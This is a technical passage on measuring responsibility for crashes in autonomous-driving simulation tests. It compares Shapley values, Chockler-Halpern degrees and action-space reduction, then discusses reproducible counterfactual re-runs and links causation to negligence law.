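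Shapley shares shrink in dense traffic because more agents divide the responsibility. If ten cars, including S, stop on a crossing and each would have blocked it alone, S gets 1/10 under both the Shapley value and Chockler and Halpern's formula. If a crash required the errors of all n agents, S's Shapley share is 1/n, but its Chockler and Halpern degree stays at 1. The same software could therefore score better just because the simulator contained more bad drivers. The number of runs needed also doubles with each extra agent, from 4 with two agents to 1,024 with ten.

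### Attribution step by step

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, compute Shapley values from a single recorded run by changing behaviour one time step at a time. For every group of agents and every step t, they construct a counterfactual world:

1. It starts from the state recorded at step t.
2. The agents in the group take the safest action available to them at that step, while the others repeat their recorded actions.
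3. From the next step onwards, all agents follow the joint policy that makes the violation least likely.

The method adds up the remaining probability of a violation over all steps and uses the total in place of v. It then divides each agent's Shapley value by the sum of all agents' values, so the degrees add up to 1.

The researchers rebuilt three crashes from US government records in the CARLA simulator and tested the method on them. They divided each road into 8 to 12 cells and gave the vehicles at most four possible moves: straight ahead, forward left, forward right and stop.

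| Crash | Degrees of responsibility | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| A car hits a standing pedestrian while a second car drives alongside | First car 1, second car 0 | 3.00 s |
| A car makes a U-turn and collides with a motorcycle; an SUV is in the motorcycle's lane | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, SUV 0 | 88.49 s |
| An SUV leaves a petrol station, merges into a truck's lane and hits the truck | SUV 1, truck 0 | 1.55 s |

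The car and the motorcycle share responsibility equally in the U-turn crash because either could have prevented it by stopping. An investigator might well object that one was turning across the road while the other was riding along its lane. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure leaves out law and convention. In the merging crash, the truck gets 0 because its only option in the model was to cruise in its lane. If braking had also been an option, some of the responsibility might have shifted to the truck.

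Assuming that everyone cooperates after the changed step can leave the agent that created the danger with no responsibility. In one version of the 8 m cut-in, S can brake no sooner than 1.0 s after A enters, and A can do nothing to help once it is in the lane. At the step when A moves over, the method assumes that S will brake in time. There is then no crash whether or not A cuts in, so the cut-in adds nothing to A's degree. The decisive step comes about 1.18 s after A enters, the last moment at which braking would have worked. Only S could have acted then, so S gets 1 and A gets 0. In the 4 m cut-in, S cannot avoid the crash once A enters, so A gets 1 and S gets 0.

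Assuming the worst about every other agent also gives poor results. Baier and colleagues calculate responsibility in two ways. Once a run departs from the recording, the optimistic version assumes that the rest of the system cooperates, and the pessimistic version assumes that it works against safety. If we apply the pessimistic version to whole agents, A cannot guarantee safety by staying in its lane, because S might swerve into it. Only S and A together can rule out a crash, so each gets a responsibility of 1/2 even at 4 m. Reference behaviour lies between these extremes and gives more sensible results. The pessimistic version is also harder to compute. For safety properties, computing the pessimistic values is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, while the optimistic values take polynomial time.

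Making the degrees sum to 1 causes a separate problem. If the scenario made a violation inevitable, no agent could have lowered the risk at any step, so every Shapley value is 0 and the final division, 0/0, gives no result. The problem is worse when a violation was nearly inevitable, because the result looks normal. Suppose S could have reduced the chance of a crash from 100% to 99%, and no other agent could have reduced it. S's Shapley value has a size of only 0.01, but the division turns it into a degree of 1. A tester can avoid this by reporting the values before the division.

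The method's computation also grows quickly with the number of vehicles. Three vehicles on eight cells, with four moves each, give 8³ × 4³ = 32,768 combinations of state and action at every step, and ten vehicles would give about 10¹⁵. To reduce the computation, Niu and colleagues propose shortlisting the agents that could have lowered the risk by acting differently while the others repeated their recorded actions. On the blocked crossing, neither S nor A could have done so alone, so the shortlist would leave out both. Niu and colleagues also state a theorem that ignoring faraway vehicles causes only a small error if influence fades quickly enough with distance, but they leave the proof to a longer version of the paper.

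### Chance and ability

When a violation is partly due to bad luck, Mu and Najib assign that part to no agent. To grade a pair of strategies, they take each group of agents and calculate the probability of a crash if that group keeps its strategies and the other agents do their best to prevent it. In their example, two cars, S and A, meet at a snowy junction where a braking car may still slide through. If both cars' strategy is to drive on, the probability of a crash is 1 when both keep to it, 0.6 when only S does, 0.2 when only A does and 0.12 when neither does.

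S's share is ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and A's is ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because even two careful drivers would have crashed 12% of the time. If both cars brake and crash anyway, each gets 0.

S gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. If p is the probability that S slides and q the probability that A does, the shares simplify to

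S: ½ (1 − p)(1 + q)
A: ½ (1 − q)(1 + p)

| Ability to stop | S | A | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| S slides 20% of the time, A 60% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| S slides 20% of the time, A never | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| S always slides, A 60% of the time | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Mu and Najib consider this sensitivity fair because a driver who could certainly have stopped had less excuse for driving on. In a safety test, however, it rewards poor equipment. In the last row, S gets a perfect record because its brakes do not work on snow. The tester can prevent this by using the stopping ability that S's specification requires instead of its actual ability.

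The measure scores strategies by their risk, regardless of what happened in the particular run. Suppose S brakes but slides into A, which did not brake. Neither car was responsible under the all-or-nothing version of the test. In the numerical version, S scores 0 and A scores 0.08, because A's choice raised the risk of a crash from 12% to 20%. A's score seems low for a crash that happened. Dividing it by the 20% chance of a crash gives 0.4, the probability that A would have stopped if it had braked.

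### Shrinking another agent's options

The measures so far all begin with the violation. *Feasible action-space reduction* begins with the freedom that one agent leaves another. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, take all the accelerations that an agent could choose, in any direction and up to a maximum strength, and find those that avoid a collision over a short period. The effect of agent i on agent j is

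(j's safe options if i acts as expected − j's actual safe options) / (j's safe options if i acts as expected)

with the result limited to the range from −1 to 1. The expected action, or *move de rigueur*, serves as reference behaviour. In the simplest version, it is to keep the same speed and direction. When a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path, it removes 30% of the pedestrian's safe options and scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down, which gives the robot 10% more options, and scores −0.1.

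In one of the collisions George and colleagues analyse, a car speeds up towards a car braking gently ahead of it. The rear car's effect on the front car is 0.5, and the front car's effect on the rear car is 0.2. Because each figure concerns one vehicle's freedom to avoid the collision, they suggest using the figures to divide the cost of the damage to each vehicle separately.

A simplified calculation shows how this works for a cut-in. Suppose S can only choose a steady braking rate of up to 6 m/s², starting 1.0 s after A enters. If A stays in its lane, every rate is safe. After an 8 m cut-in, 3 m remain when S starts braking, so S needs at least 5² / (2 × 3) ≈ 4.2 m/s². A has removed 69% of the safe options and scores 0.69. After a 4 m cut-in, no rate is enough, and A scores 1.

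A's score would be the same if S had braked in time to avoid the crash, because it does not depend on what S did. This makes the measure useful for near misses, but a poor substitute for a causal test of the crash. It can also miss S's error. If the expected action is to keep the same speed and direction, S's failure to brake matches that action, so S scores 0. George and colleagues suggest that the expected action could instead come from a model such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which would count S's failure to brake.

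Overdetermination leaves a gap. In another of their examples, two agents close in on a third from opposite sides and leave it no safe option. Each scores 0, because the other would have caused a collision anyway. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, apply the same formula to groups by replacing the actions of all their members at once. They distinguish four ways to restrict another agent:

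- *Solo influence*: the agent reduces the other's options by itself.
- *Coupled influence*: several agents reduce them together, although none does so alone.
- *Mediated influence*: the agent has no effect alone but adds to the effect of others.
- *Mediated coupled influence*: several agents together add to the effect of others, although none of them does so individually.

Holding every member of a group responsible would also blame bystanders, so an algorithm searches for the smallest groups that have an effect. It ranks solo and coupled influences first, then adds agents whose effect appears only in combination with those already ranked. In a simulated crossing with a robot and seven pedestrians, the robot restricted three pedestrians by the individual measure and all seven by the group measure. The algorithm's rankings had a correlation of at least 0.93 with Shapley value rankings for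 every affected agent. Because it ranks agents without quantifying their responsibility, the researchers suggest using Shapley values to divide penalties once the algorithm has identified the agents involved.

They also ran 250 random cases in each of three kinds of traffic. Group effects were strongest among aggressive agents and weakened as the agents moved further apart. Individual scores are therefore most likely to miss these effects when driving software is tested in deliberately hostile traffic. The simulations used a coarse grid and agents that did not respond to one another, so they are weak evidence of how often group effects occur on real roads.

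### The measures on the running cases

In the comparison below, S needs at least 1.0 s to react, and A's only alternative is to stay in its lane. The row for Niu and colleagues is based on the assumption that A cannot help once it has cut in. The last row uses the simplified braking calculation, with S expected to keep its speed.

| Measure | 8 m cut-in (S / A) | 4 m cut-in (S / A) | Blocked crossing (S / A) | S's total for the 30 violations |
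|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | ½ / ½ | 15 |
| Shapley value of the four runs | ½ / ½ | 0 / 1 | ½ / ½ | 10 |
| Niu and colleagues | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | ½ / ½ | 15 |
| Mu and Najib | ½ / ½ | 0 / 1 | ½ / ½ | 10 |
| Individual action-space reduction | 0 / 0.69 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 |

The measures agree about S at 4 m, where it could not have avoided the violation, and disagree most at 8 m, where both cars made a mistake. For a safety score, Chockler and Halpern's degree seems best, because it does not reduce S's responsibility for a necessary error when another agent also makes one. Shapley shares are better suited to dividing a bill, which has a fixed total. With either measure, the tester should also report how many violations S helped to cause, since a total of 10 could mean ten serious errors or a hundred small shares of responsibility.

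When responsibility is used in training, the agents' shares do not have to add up to a fixed total. In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) train cooperating cars to merge from a slip road and score each car by the avoidable risk it creates. For every action, a model generates eight possible futures and averages the cost of the worst two. A car's responsibility, χ, is how much this figure exceeds the average under a safer reference policy, summed over the vehicles the car affects and averaged over the episode. The strength of the correction to the car's policy is 1 + χ / (χ + 1), which rises from 1 towards 2 as χ grows. Several cars can receive strong corrections at once, and a car that adds no avoidable risk receives no extra correction.

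In dense traffic, the method achieved a successful merge rate of 31.00%, compared with 18.67% for the best competing method, and its crash rate was 56% lower than that of the safest competing method. These gains come from the whole training method, which also rewards cars for helping one another and checks each policy update against safety limits. Many of the remaining episodes ended with neither a crash nor a completed merge, and these would look like successes if judged by crash rate alone.

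## Running the counterfactual in a simulator

In the cut-in examples so far, a short formula gives the outcome of every counterfactual run, with S hitting A if 5R + 2.1 is at least the gap. A full driving simulator has no such formula. It moves every vehicle step by step, usually with some randomness, so a tester has to rerun the episode to find out what would have happened with a 1.0 s reaction time. The result means little unless the rerun matches the original in everything except the reaction time.

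### The re-run procedure

1. Recover the context. Load the state of the simulated world at the point where the comparison starts, along with whatever determines the later random draws.
2. Re-run the episode with nothing changed and check that it reproduces the recording, including the violation.
3. Replace the chosen behaviour, such as S's reaction time, with reference behaviour.
4. Run the episode again from the same state with the same random draws.
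5. Apply the violation condition to both runs and compare.

In the decision-process models of Triantafyllou and colleagues, the context is a list of noise terms. In a working simulator, it can also include unrecognized sources of randomness, such as the order in which processor threads finish.

The unchanged re-run is needed even though it takes time and should produce nothing new. Without it, a tester who sees the collision disappear cannot tell whether the faster reaction prevented it or the replay was faulty.

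### Shared random numbers

Simulators take their random numbers from a generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, the *seed*, into a long fixed sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Using it for both the original and the changed run is known as the method of *common random numbers*, and it also reduces the number of runs a tester needs. If Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes with and without the conduct in question, the variance of the average difference over M pairs of runs is

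[Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / M

The covariance is zero when the two runs use unrelated random numbers. In the earlier set of cut-ins, with gaps spread evenly from 4 m to 12 m, testing both reaction times on the same gaps cuts the variance from about 0.45/M to 0.21/M, so a tester needs fewer than half as many pairs for the same precision.

Two runs with the same seed can still use different random numbers for the same event. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) shows this with a model of an epidemic. The program draws one number to decide whether person 1 catches the disease. If so, it draws another for the incubation time, then moves on to person 2. When person 1 is infected, the third number in the sequence decides whether person 2 is infected too. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips the incubation draw and uses the second number for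 person 2. Person 2's outcome may then change only because the numbers have shifted.

The program's causal model contains an arrow that the scientists never intended. Let I₁ be 1 if person 1 is infected and 0 otherwise, and let K₂ be the position in the sequence of the number used for person 2. Then K₂ = 2 + I₁, so person 1's infection affects person 2's by changing which number the program uses for person 2.

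The same thing can happen in a driving simulation. Suppose the simulator draws a random number for tyre grip when S starts to brake, and another for B's reaction time 1.2 s after A cuts in. In the recording, S brakes at 1.5 s, so B gets the next number in the sequence and S gets the one after. In the counterfactual run, S brakes at 1.0 s, so the two numbers are swapped. If B now hits S from behind, the cause may be the earlier braking, or it may be that B drew a slower reaction time.

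*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) found that paired runs of epidemiological simulations soon lose their correlation after the first difference between them, which spoils the comparison. Giving each type of event its own sequence of random numbers helps, but the numbers can still shift between events of the same type.

Buffalo and colleagues instead compute each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event:

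U = g(seed, event label)

If car B's reaction is labelled, for example, "reaction, car B, first cut-in", it receives the same random number however many draws came before it. A simple way to find shifts in the random numbers of an existing simulator is to add a change that should have no effect, such as, in an epidemic model, a placebo vaccine that uses up a random number without protecting anyone. If the outcome changes, the simulator has a fault, but identical outcomes don't rule one out.

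The tester still has to decide what counts as the same event. Suppose S slows down, so a different car reaches a junction first. The tester could attach the random draw to a particular car or to whichever car arrives first. Buffalo and colleagues discuss the equivalent choice for a patient who meets a different nurse. Attaching the draw to the encounter assumes that the model already includes every relevant difference between the nurses. No software can make this choice automatically, because the choice defines what the tester means by "everything else being equal".

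### Snapshots and replay certificates

A tester who wants to change only the last few seconds of an episode can save a snapshot and restart from it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested whether such restarts reproduce the original run. They used a benchmark for language-model agents in which calls to software tools fail at random, and replaced the model with a fixed policy so that it could not add variation. They saved 24 states and compared what followed each one in the original run with what followed after a restart.

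| Comparison | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Live run and a fresh run with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and an identical snapshot restored with the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Live run and a snapshot restored with the random sequence's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
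| Five restored copies, compared with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots matched the live states exactly in every field they contained, but no field recorded how far the live run had advanced through its random sequence, so a restored copy started the sequence again from the beginning. With unrelated random numbers, Pakhomov and Nijkamp would have expected about 11 and 20 states to differ, so restoring the seed alone helped very little.

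Comparing the five copies with one another misses this error because they all restart from the same wrong position and make identical draws. A tester could easily take their agreement as proof that the restoration works. Exposing the error requires a comparison with the live run or with a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps. A checksum of the snapshot also misses the error. It caught all 45 single-field changes that the researchers introduced as a check, but it cannot cover a field that the snapshot lacks.

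Changing the pattern of failed calls never affected the benchmark's final grade in these comparisons, because the policy retried each failed call up to ten times. A driving test may be more sensitive to such changes, because a single random draw can decide whether two cars collide.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish a *replay certificate*, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the live run under a fixed policy. A claim about a single episode needs exact agreement, while a claim about failure rates only needs restored runs to have the same spread of outcomes as live runs. They found no earlier work on agent failures that reported a replay certificate.

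A certificate also catches simpler mistakes. In a second environment, a check of the restored state revealed that the program was still using a database in memory and silently ignoring the files the researchers had restored. However, even if the 24 states had been a random sample, finding zero differences would still have been compatible with a true difference rate of up to 14%.

### One random process, several counterfactuals

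Even after restoring every random number, we still have to choose a causal model. Several models of a random process can produce exactly the same probabilities but different predictions of what would have happened in a given run. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) demonstrates this with four unnamed outcomes. For illustration, suppose the outcomes are A's possible moves and their probabilities depend on whether S slows down.

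| A's move | Probability if S holds its speed | Probability if S slows |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 25% | 0% |
| Stay in lane | 25% | 25% |
| Cut in | 30% | 25% |
| Drop back | 20% | 50% |

In the recording, S held its speed and A stayed in its lane. A program commonly chooses a move by drawing a number between 0 and 1, with that range divided among the moves in the order they are listed. Since A stayed in its lane, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. If S slows, staying in lane takes up 0 to 0.25 and cutting in takes up 0.25 to 0.5, so A would have cut in. But if the programmer had listed "drop back" before "cut in", A would have dropped back. Both programs match every percentage in the table, so no amount of data about A's behaviour could show which one is right.

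Slowing made A less likely to cut in and left its probability of staying in lane unchanged, so it is odd to conclude that A would have cut in. Oberst and Sontag exclude such results with a condition they call *counterfactual stability*, which allows the outcome to change from i to j only if j's probability rose by a larger factor than i's. The only change it allows here is from staying in lane to dropping back, which became 2.5 times as likely.

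The *Gumbel-max* model satisfies this condition. It gives each move j its own random number Gⱼ from a bell-like, lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, and picks the move with the largest value of

log pⱼ + Gⱼ

where pⱼ is the move's probability. For the counterfactual, the tester works out which values of G fit the recorded move, keeps them and changes only the probabilities. In this example, A would have stayed in its lane with a probability of 77% and dropped back with a probability of 23%.

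The stability assumption gives a single answer for any process with a fixed list of outcomes, even when the tester knows only their probabilities. With two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, the condition that fixes the probability of necessity. Triantafyllou and colleagues used Gumbel-max models in their Goofspiel experiment for this reason. But data cannot confirm the assumption, and Oberst and Sontag present it as a matter of causal intuition.

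Every model that fits the probabilities gives the same crash rate over many episodes, but the models differ on which crashes S could have prevented. The choice of model therefore matters when a tester is deciding whether to excuse a crash, but not when the test only measures the crash rate. When the tester writes the other agents' code, it seems best to use the Gumbel-max rule from the start, so that the answer doesn't depend on the order in which the options are listed.

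### Simulators that do not repeat themselves

Some variation comes from the computer rather than the model. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues ran six scenarios 1,000 times each in an early version of CARLA, a simulator built on a video-game engine. The vehicles and pedestrians followed fixed routes, so every repeat should have been identical. They measured how far positions spread around the average path and set 1 cm as the acceptable limit.

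| Scenario | Largest spread, all results | Largest spread, load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | Almost zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The results were less repeatable when the computer was busy or when a run included a collision involving a car. The engine's settings for greater determinism made little difference. Because collisions had this effect, Chance and colleagues advise testers to stop a run at the first one. Testers who follow this advice could not use the simulator for events such as the dragging in San Francisco, which began after an impact.

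Possible causes of differences between repeated runs of the same simulation include parallel processing, which can change the order of calculations, and physics steps whose length varies with the computer's speed. Rounding errors are not a cause by themselves, because the same calculation in the same order gives the same error each time.

Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three differed by more than about 10 cm. A tester who ran only 100 repeats would have had a 74% chance of seeing no deviation. A 10 cm difference could change a verdict, because if A cuts in 7.2 m ahead and S reacts in 1.0 s, S avoids A by only about 10 cm.

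Engineers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the software. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of test cases were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of driving scenarios in CARLA to be potentially flaky. It attributes the problem partly to simulator bugs and the rendering engine. The simulators and definitions differ, so neither figure can replace a measurement on the tester's own system.

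The software under test can add randomness too. One of the systems in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) uses a generative policy that may choose different actions for the same instruction and starting state. Removing the simulator's randomness would not make that system's runs repeatable.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes a different remedy, which is to run the same test in several simulators and prioritize the results on which they agree. Agreement makes it less likely that one simulator's quirks caused the failure. For a counterfactual, however, each simulator would first have to reproduce the recorded crash, which may be difficult when their physics differ.

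### Replay and reactive traffic in AETHER

The choice between replayed and reactive traffic can matter far more than the noise. Li and colleagues compared the two in AETHER, a testbed that rebuilds recorded street scenes in three dimensions and renders what a planner's cameras and laser scanner would detect as it drives through them. They ran four planners in 55 scenes, with three starting positions in each. Four episodes failed for technical reasons, leaving 656 that they could pair across the two kinds of traffic.

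In the reactive version, each recorded vehicle keeps to its original path and speed until something blocks it. It then brakes according to the Intelligent Driver Model and later catches up with its recorded timing. Extra vehicles keep the road busy. Pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements. The planner counts as at fault for a collision unless its car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

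| Planner | Not at fault, replay → reactive | At fault, replay → reactive | Change in at-fault rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 50 → 1 | 28 → 32 | +0.03 (−0.05 to 0.12) |
| UniAD | 52 → 0 | 26 → 29 | +0.02 (−0.08 to 0.12) |
| GaussianFusion | 58 → 8 | 24 → 32 | +0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11) |
| VAD | 35 → 0 | 35 → 46 | +0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) |
| All | 195 → 9 | 113 → 139 | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

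Collisions that were not the planner's fault clearly decreased. Under replay, 98% of them were rear-end collisions, and the planner braked harshly before only 6%.

The evidence on at-fault collisions is weaker. According to the paper's abstract, replay under-counts them, but every interval in the table includes zero. Still, the increase appears for all four planners. A plausible explanation is that when a replayed car hits the planner's car and ends the episode early, the planner has less time to make its own mistake.

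AETHER also marks each simulation step as trusted or not. Rendered images become less accurate as the car moves away from the recorded route, and a planner might then crash because of a rendering error. The researchers measured how far sideways a car could move before the planner's object detection fell below 90% of its accuracy on the route. The limit was 3 m for UniAD and 2 m for VAD. A step is trusted if the car is within this distance of the recorded route and its heading is within 10° of the recorded one.

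By this standard, 78% of steps were trusted, but only 64% of the at-fault collisions under reactive traffic happened in a trusted step. Li and colleagues attribute those collisions to the planner and report the rest separately. The flag is imperfect because TransFuser and GaussianFusion have no readable object detection and are assigned UniAD's limit instead, and because accurate detection does not guarantee that the planner's other inputs are sound. A counterfactual run needs such a flag even more than an ordinary test does, because reference behaviour can take S away from the recording by design, for example by swerving.

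To measure noise, the researchers repeated episodes in 20 of the scenes without changing anything. The collision outcome flipped in at least about 5% of UniAD's episodes and 6% of TransFuser's, even though the simulator fixes its random seeds. Replacing the recorded traffic with three IDM cars flipped the outcome in 52% and 45% of episodes, respectively, and raised UniAD's score from 0.44 to 0.59. The replacement changed both the number of cars and their behaviour, so it gives an upper limit on the effect of behaviour alone. Even so, a tester could work hard on repeatability and still get the wrong verdict because the traffic is unrealistic.

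Noise alone seems unlikely to explain the 26 additional at-fault collisions. If 5% of the 656 pairs flipped at random, the total would typically move by about √(656 × 0.05) ≈ 6 in either direction. The published intervals are wide because they also allow for differences between scenes. Replay probably hid some planner errors in these 55 scenes, but it might not in others.

AETHER's reactive cars brake for vehicles ahead of them but do not change lanes or respond to a car behind. A would cut in at its recorded time whether or not S slowed, so the verdict on the 2 m cut-in would be the same as under log replay. The researchers have not compared the simulated traffic with real driving. The simulation also moves in steps of 0.25 s, which is coarse for a cut-in at 8 m, where the verdict changes at a reaction time of 1.18 s.

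### How many repeats

Suppose a tester re-runs 1,000 crashes, replacing S's behaviour with reference behaviour, and S's conduct was truly a but-for cause of 150 of them, about the share Lu and colleagues found with AV-Fuzzer. Suppose also that each re-run has an independent 5% chance of showing the wrong outcome. The tester counts a crash against S if the collision disappears in enough of its re-runs.

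| Rule for charging S | True causes found (of 150) | Crashes wrongly charged (of 850) | Share of charges that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| It disappears in a single re-run | 143 | 43 | 23% |
| It disappears in both of two | 135 | 2 | 1.5% |
| It disappears in at least two of three | 149 | 6 | 4% |
| It disappears in at least three of five | 150 | 1 | 0.7% |

With a single re-run, nearly a quarter of the charges against S would be wrong. Requiring both of two re-runs to support a charge removes most of these errors but misses 15 real causes. With five re-runs, almost all the verdicts are correct under these assumptions.

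The assumptions may be too optimistic. AETHER's flip rate covers all episodes, whereas a tester re-runs only those with a violation. Under reactive traffic, UniAD collided in about 18% of its episodes. If half of the 5% of episodes that flipped lost a collision and half gained one, about 14% of collisions would disappear in an unchanged re-run. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different sets of scenes. At 14%, the three-of-five rule would wrongly charge S with about 19 crashes, and reducing that to fewer than two would take a majority rule over 11 re-runs.

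Noise also probably affects some episodes more than others. A 5% flip rate could mean that 90% of episodes always end the same way and the other 10% have an equal chance of ending either way. More repeats can't produce a reliable yes or no for those episodes. The tester should report how often the collision occurred with S's actual conduct and how often with the reference. This requires repeating the unchanged episode too, and small differences take many runs to detect. Detecting a fall in the chance of a crash from 95% to 75%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, takes about 49 runs of each version.

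The running time is manageable for clear cases. With each version run five times, the four-run method takes 20 runs, or about 12 minutes at DoppelTest's average speed and 43 minutes in AETHER, where a 12 s episode takes just over two minutes. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) averaged about 13 minutes each, so 20 runs would take more than four hours. A sensible compromise is to re-run each version twice at first and add more runs only if the results differ or the cars narrowly miss each other.

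### Querying the decision code

Analysing the code that made the decision sometimes makes re-running the simulation unnecessary. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents an early tool for this, called soid. It translates the possible paths through a program into logical formulas, then passes them to a *solver*, software that either finds values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist.

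Starting from the logged inputs, an investigator can use a factual query to find out what the program decided. A "might" query tests whether at least one input in a range would lead to a certain decision, and a "would" query tests whether every input in that range would. If the log records another car at position 1.376, for example, one query can cover every position from 1.0 to 1.5. A simulator would have to sample that range point by point and could miss a single position where the program behaves differently.

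In the main example, a self-driving car enters a junction without right of way because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on, and they collide. Judson and colleagues consider three explanations that fit the recorded crash and use two counterfactual questions to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Might a different signal have made it wait? | If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling, would it have waited? |
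|---|---|---|
| It drove reasonably | Yes | No |
| It was reckless | No | No |
| Its design was to cause crashes | No | Yes |

In the last case, the car would have waited to lure the other car into its path. Simulating only the recorded crash could not distinguish this car from the reasonable one, since both enter the junction when they see the signal.

The tool has no model of the surroundings and keeps the outside world fixed while the program decides, so it can show what S would have done but not what would have happened next. For the 8 m cut-in, an investigator could use it to check whether S would brake for a car at any distance between 1 m and 8 m with a closing speed of 5 m/s. The investigator would still need a formula or a simulator to find out whether braking would have prevented the crash.

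Solver queries also require access to the program and much more computation than ordinary testing. Judson and colleagues demonstrated the tool on laboratory examples, including a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning. A complete modern driving system would be far harder to analyse. The method suits a small, separate piece of decision code, such as an emergency braking rule, when a team wants to know whether any input in a given range would make it fail to brake.

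## Cause without fault: duty and breach

An agent may have done nothing wrong even when reliable counterfactual runs show that its conduct caused a crash. Suppose A moves into the lane 34.6 m ahead of S, the safe distance calculated earlier, and S does nothing for 7 s and drives into A. A's lane change was proper, but the crash would not have happened if A had stayed in its own lane, so the lane change is an actual cause if the tester allows that alternative. Conversely, in the 4 m cut-in, S carelessly takes 1.5 s to react, but its carelessness does not cause the crash, because a 1.0 s reaction would have ended in a crash too.

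A causal test alone does not establish which conduct was proper. The tester also needs a statement of what each agent ought to have done, and negligence law has a long-established way of combining the two.

### The four elements of negligence

VCU Libraries' *20.3 Negligence Torts*, a textbook chapter, explains that a claimant must prove four elements. Each has a counterpart in a simulation:

- *Duty*: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care. In a simulation, this is a written rule that applies to the agent.
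- *Breach*: the defendant failed to act as a reasonable person would. The tester checks the log against the rule.
- *Causation*: the breach caused the injury. The tester replaces the breach with compliance and runs the episode again.
- *Harm*: the claimant suffered damage. This is the violation, together with its severity.

Suppose S must start braking within 1.0 s of a car entering its lane, A must leave a 34.6 m gap when it moves in, B must stay 20 m behind S, and no car may stop on a crossing. The table shows how these duties apply to the running cases. When an agent complied, the causation column compares what it did with staying in its lane.

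| Case | Agent | Breach? | Cause? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m cut-in, S reacts after 1.5 s | S | Yes | Yes | At fault |
| 8 m cut-in, S reacts after 1.5 s | A | Yes | Yes | At fault |
| 4 m cut-in, S reacts after 1.5 s | S | Yes | No | Careless, but not at fault for the crash |
| 34.6 m cut-in, S does nothing for 7 s | A | No | Yes | A cause without fault |
| 8 m cut-in with B too close behind S | B | Yes | No | Careless, but not at fault for the crash |
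| Blocked crossing | S and A | Yes | Part of a cause | Both at fault |

A safety team should record a breach that harmed nobody, even though a court has no reason to award damages for it, because the slow reaction that made no difference at 4 m is the same defect that caused the crash at 8 m.

According to the UBC Wiki, courts have described negligence with anywhere from two to five elements. Some scholars prefer five because "cause" covers both factual causation, which the counterfactual tests address, and *proximate cause*, which concerns whether the harm is too remote from the conduct. Suppose the crash between S and A blocks the road, and ten minutes later another car runs into the end of the queue. S's late reaction is a but-for cause of the second crash, but few people would count that crash against S. A tester can set a similar limit by deciding in advance which events count and for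 how long after the breach.

### What the agent knew

Whether conduct was careless often depends on what the agent could have known. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, the average described earlier, accounts for this. In one of their examples, Suzy is about to throw a rock at a bottle and thinks four situations are equally likely. The bottle may already be broken, in which case her responsibility is 0. Her rock and Billy's may hit together, which gives 1/2. Her rock may arrive first, or Billy may not throw, and each gives 1. Her degree of blame is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 5/8.

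The result depends on which beliefs go into the average. A marksman who is wrongly certain that his rifle holds a blank has a degree of blame of 0, even if he fires the fatal bullet. A driving system that assigns no probability to a hidden pedestrian would escape blame in the same way. Chockler and Halpern therefore distinguish the beliefs the agent had before acting, those it should have had, and those it holds afterwards, and note that different legal theories have treated each as relevant.

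Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, compares probabilities directly and adds the cost of acting differently. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a violation V,

δ = max(0, P(V if a) − P(V if a′))

blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

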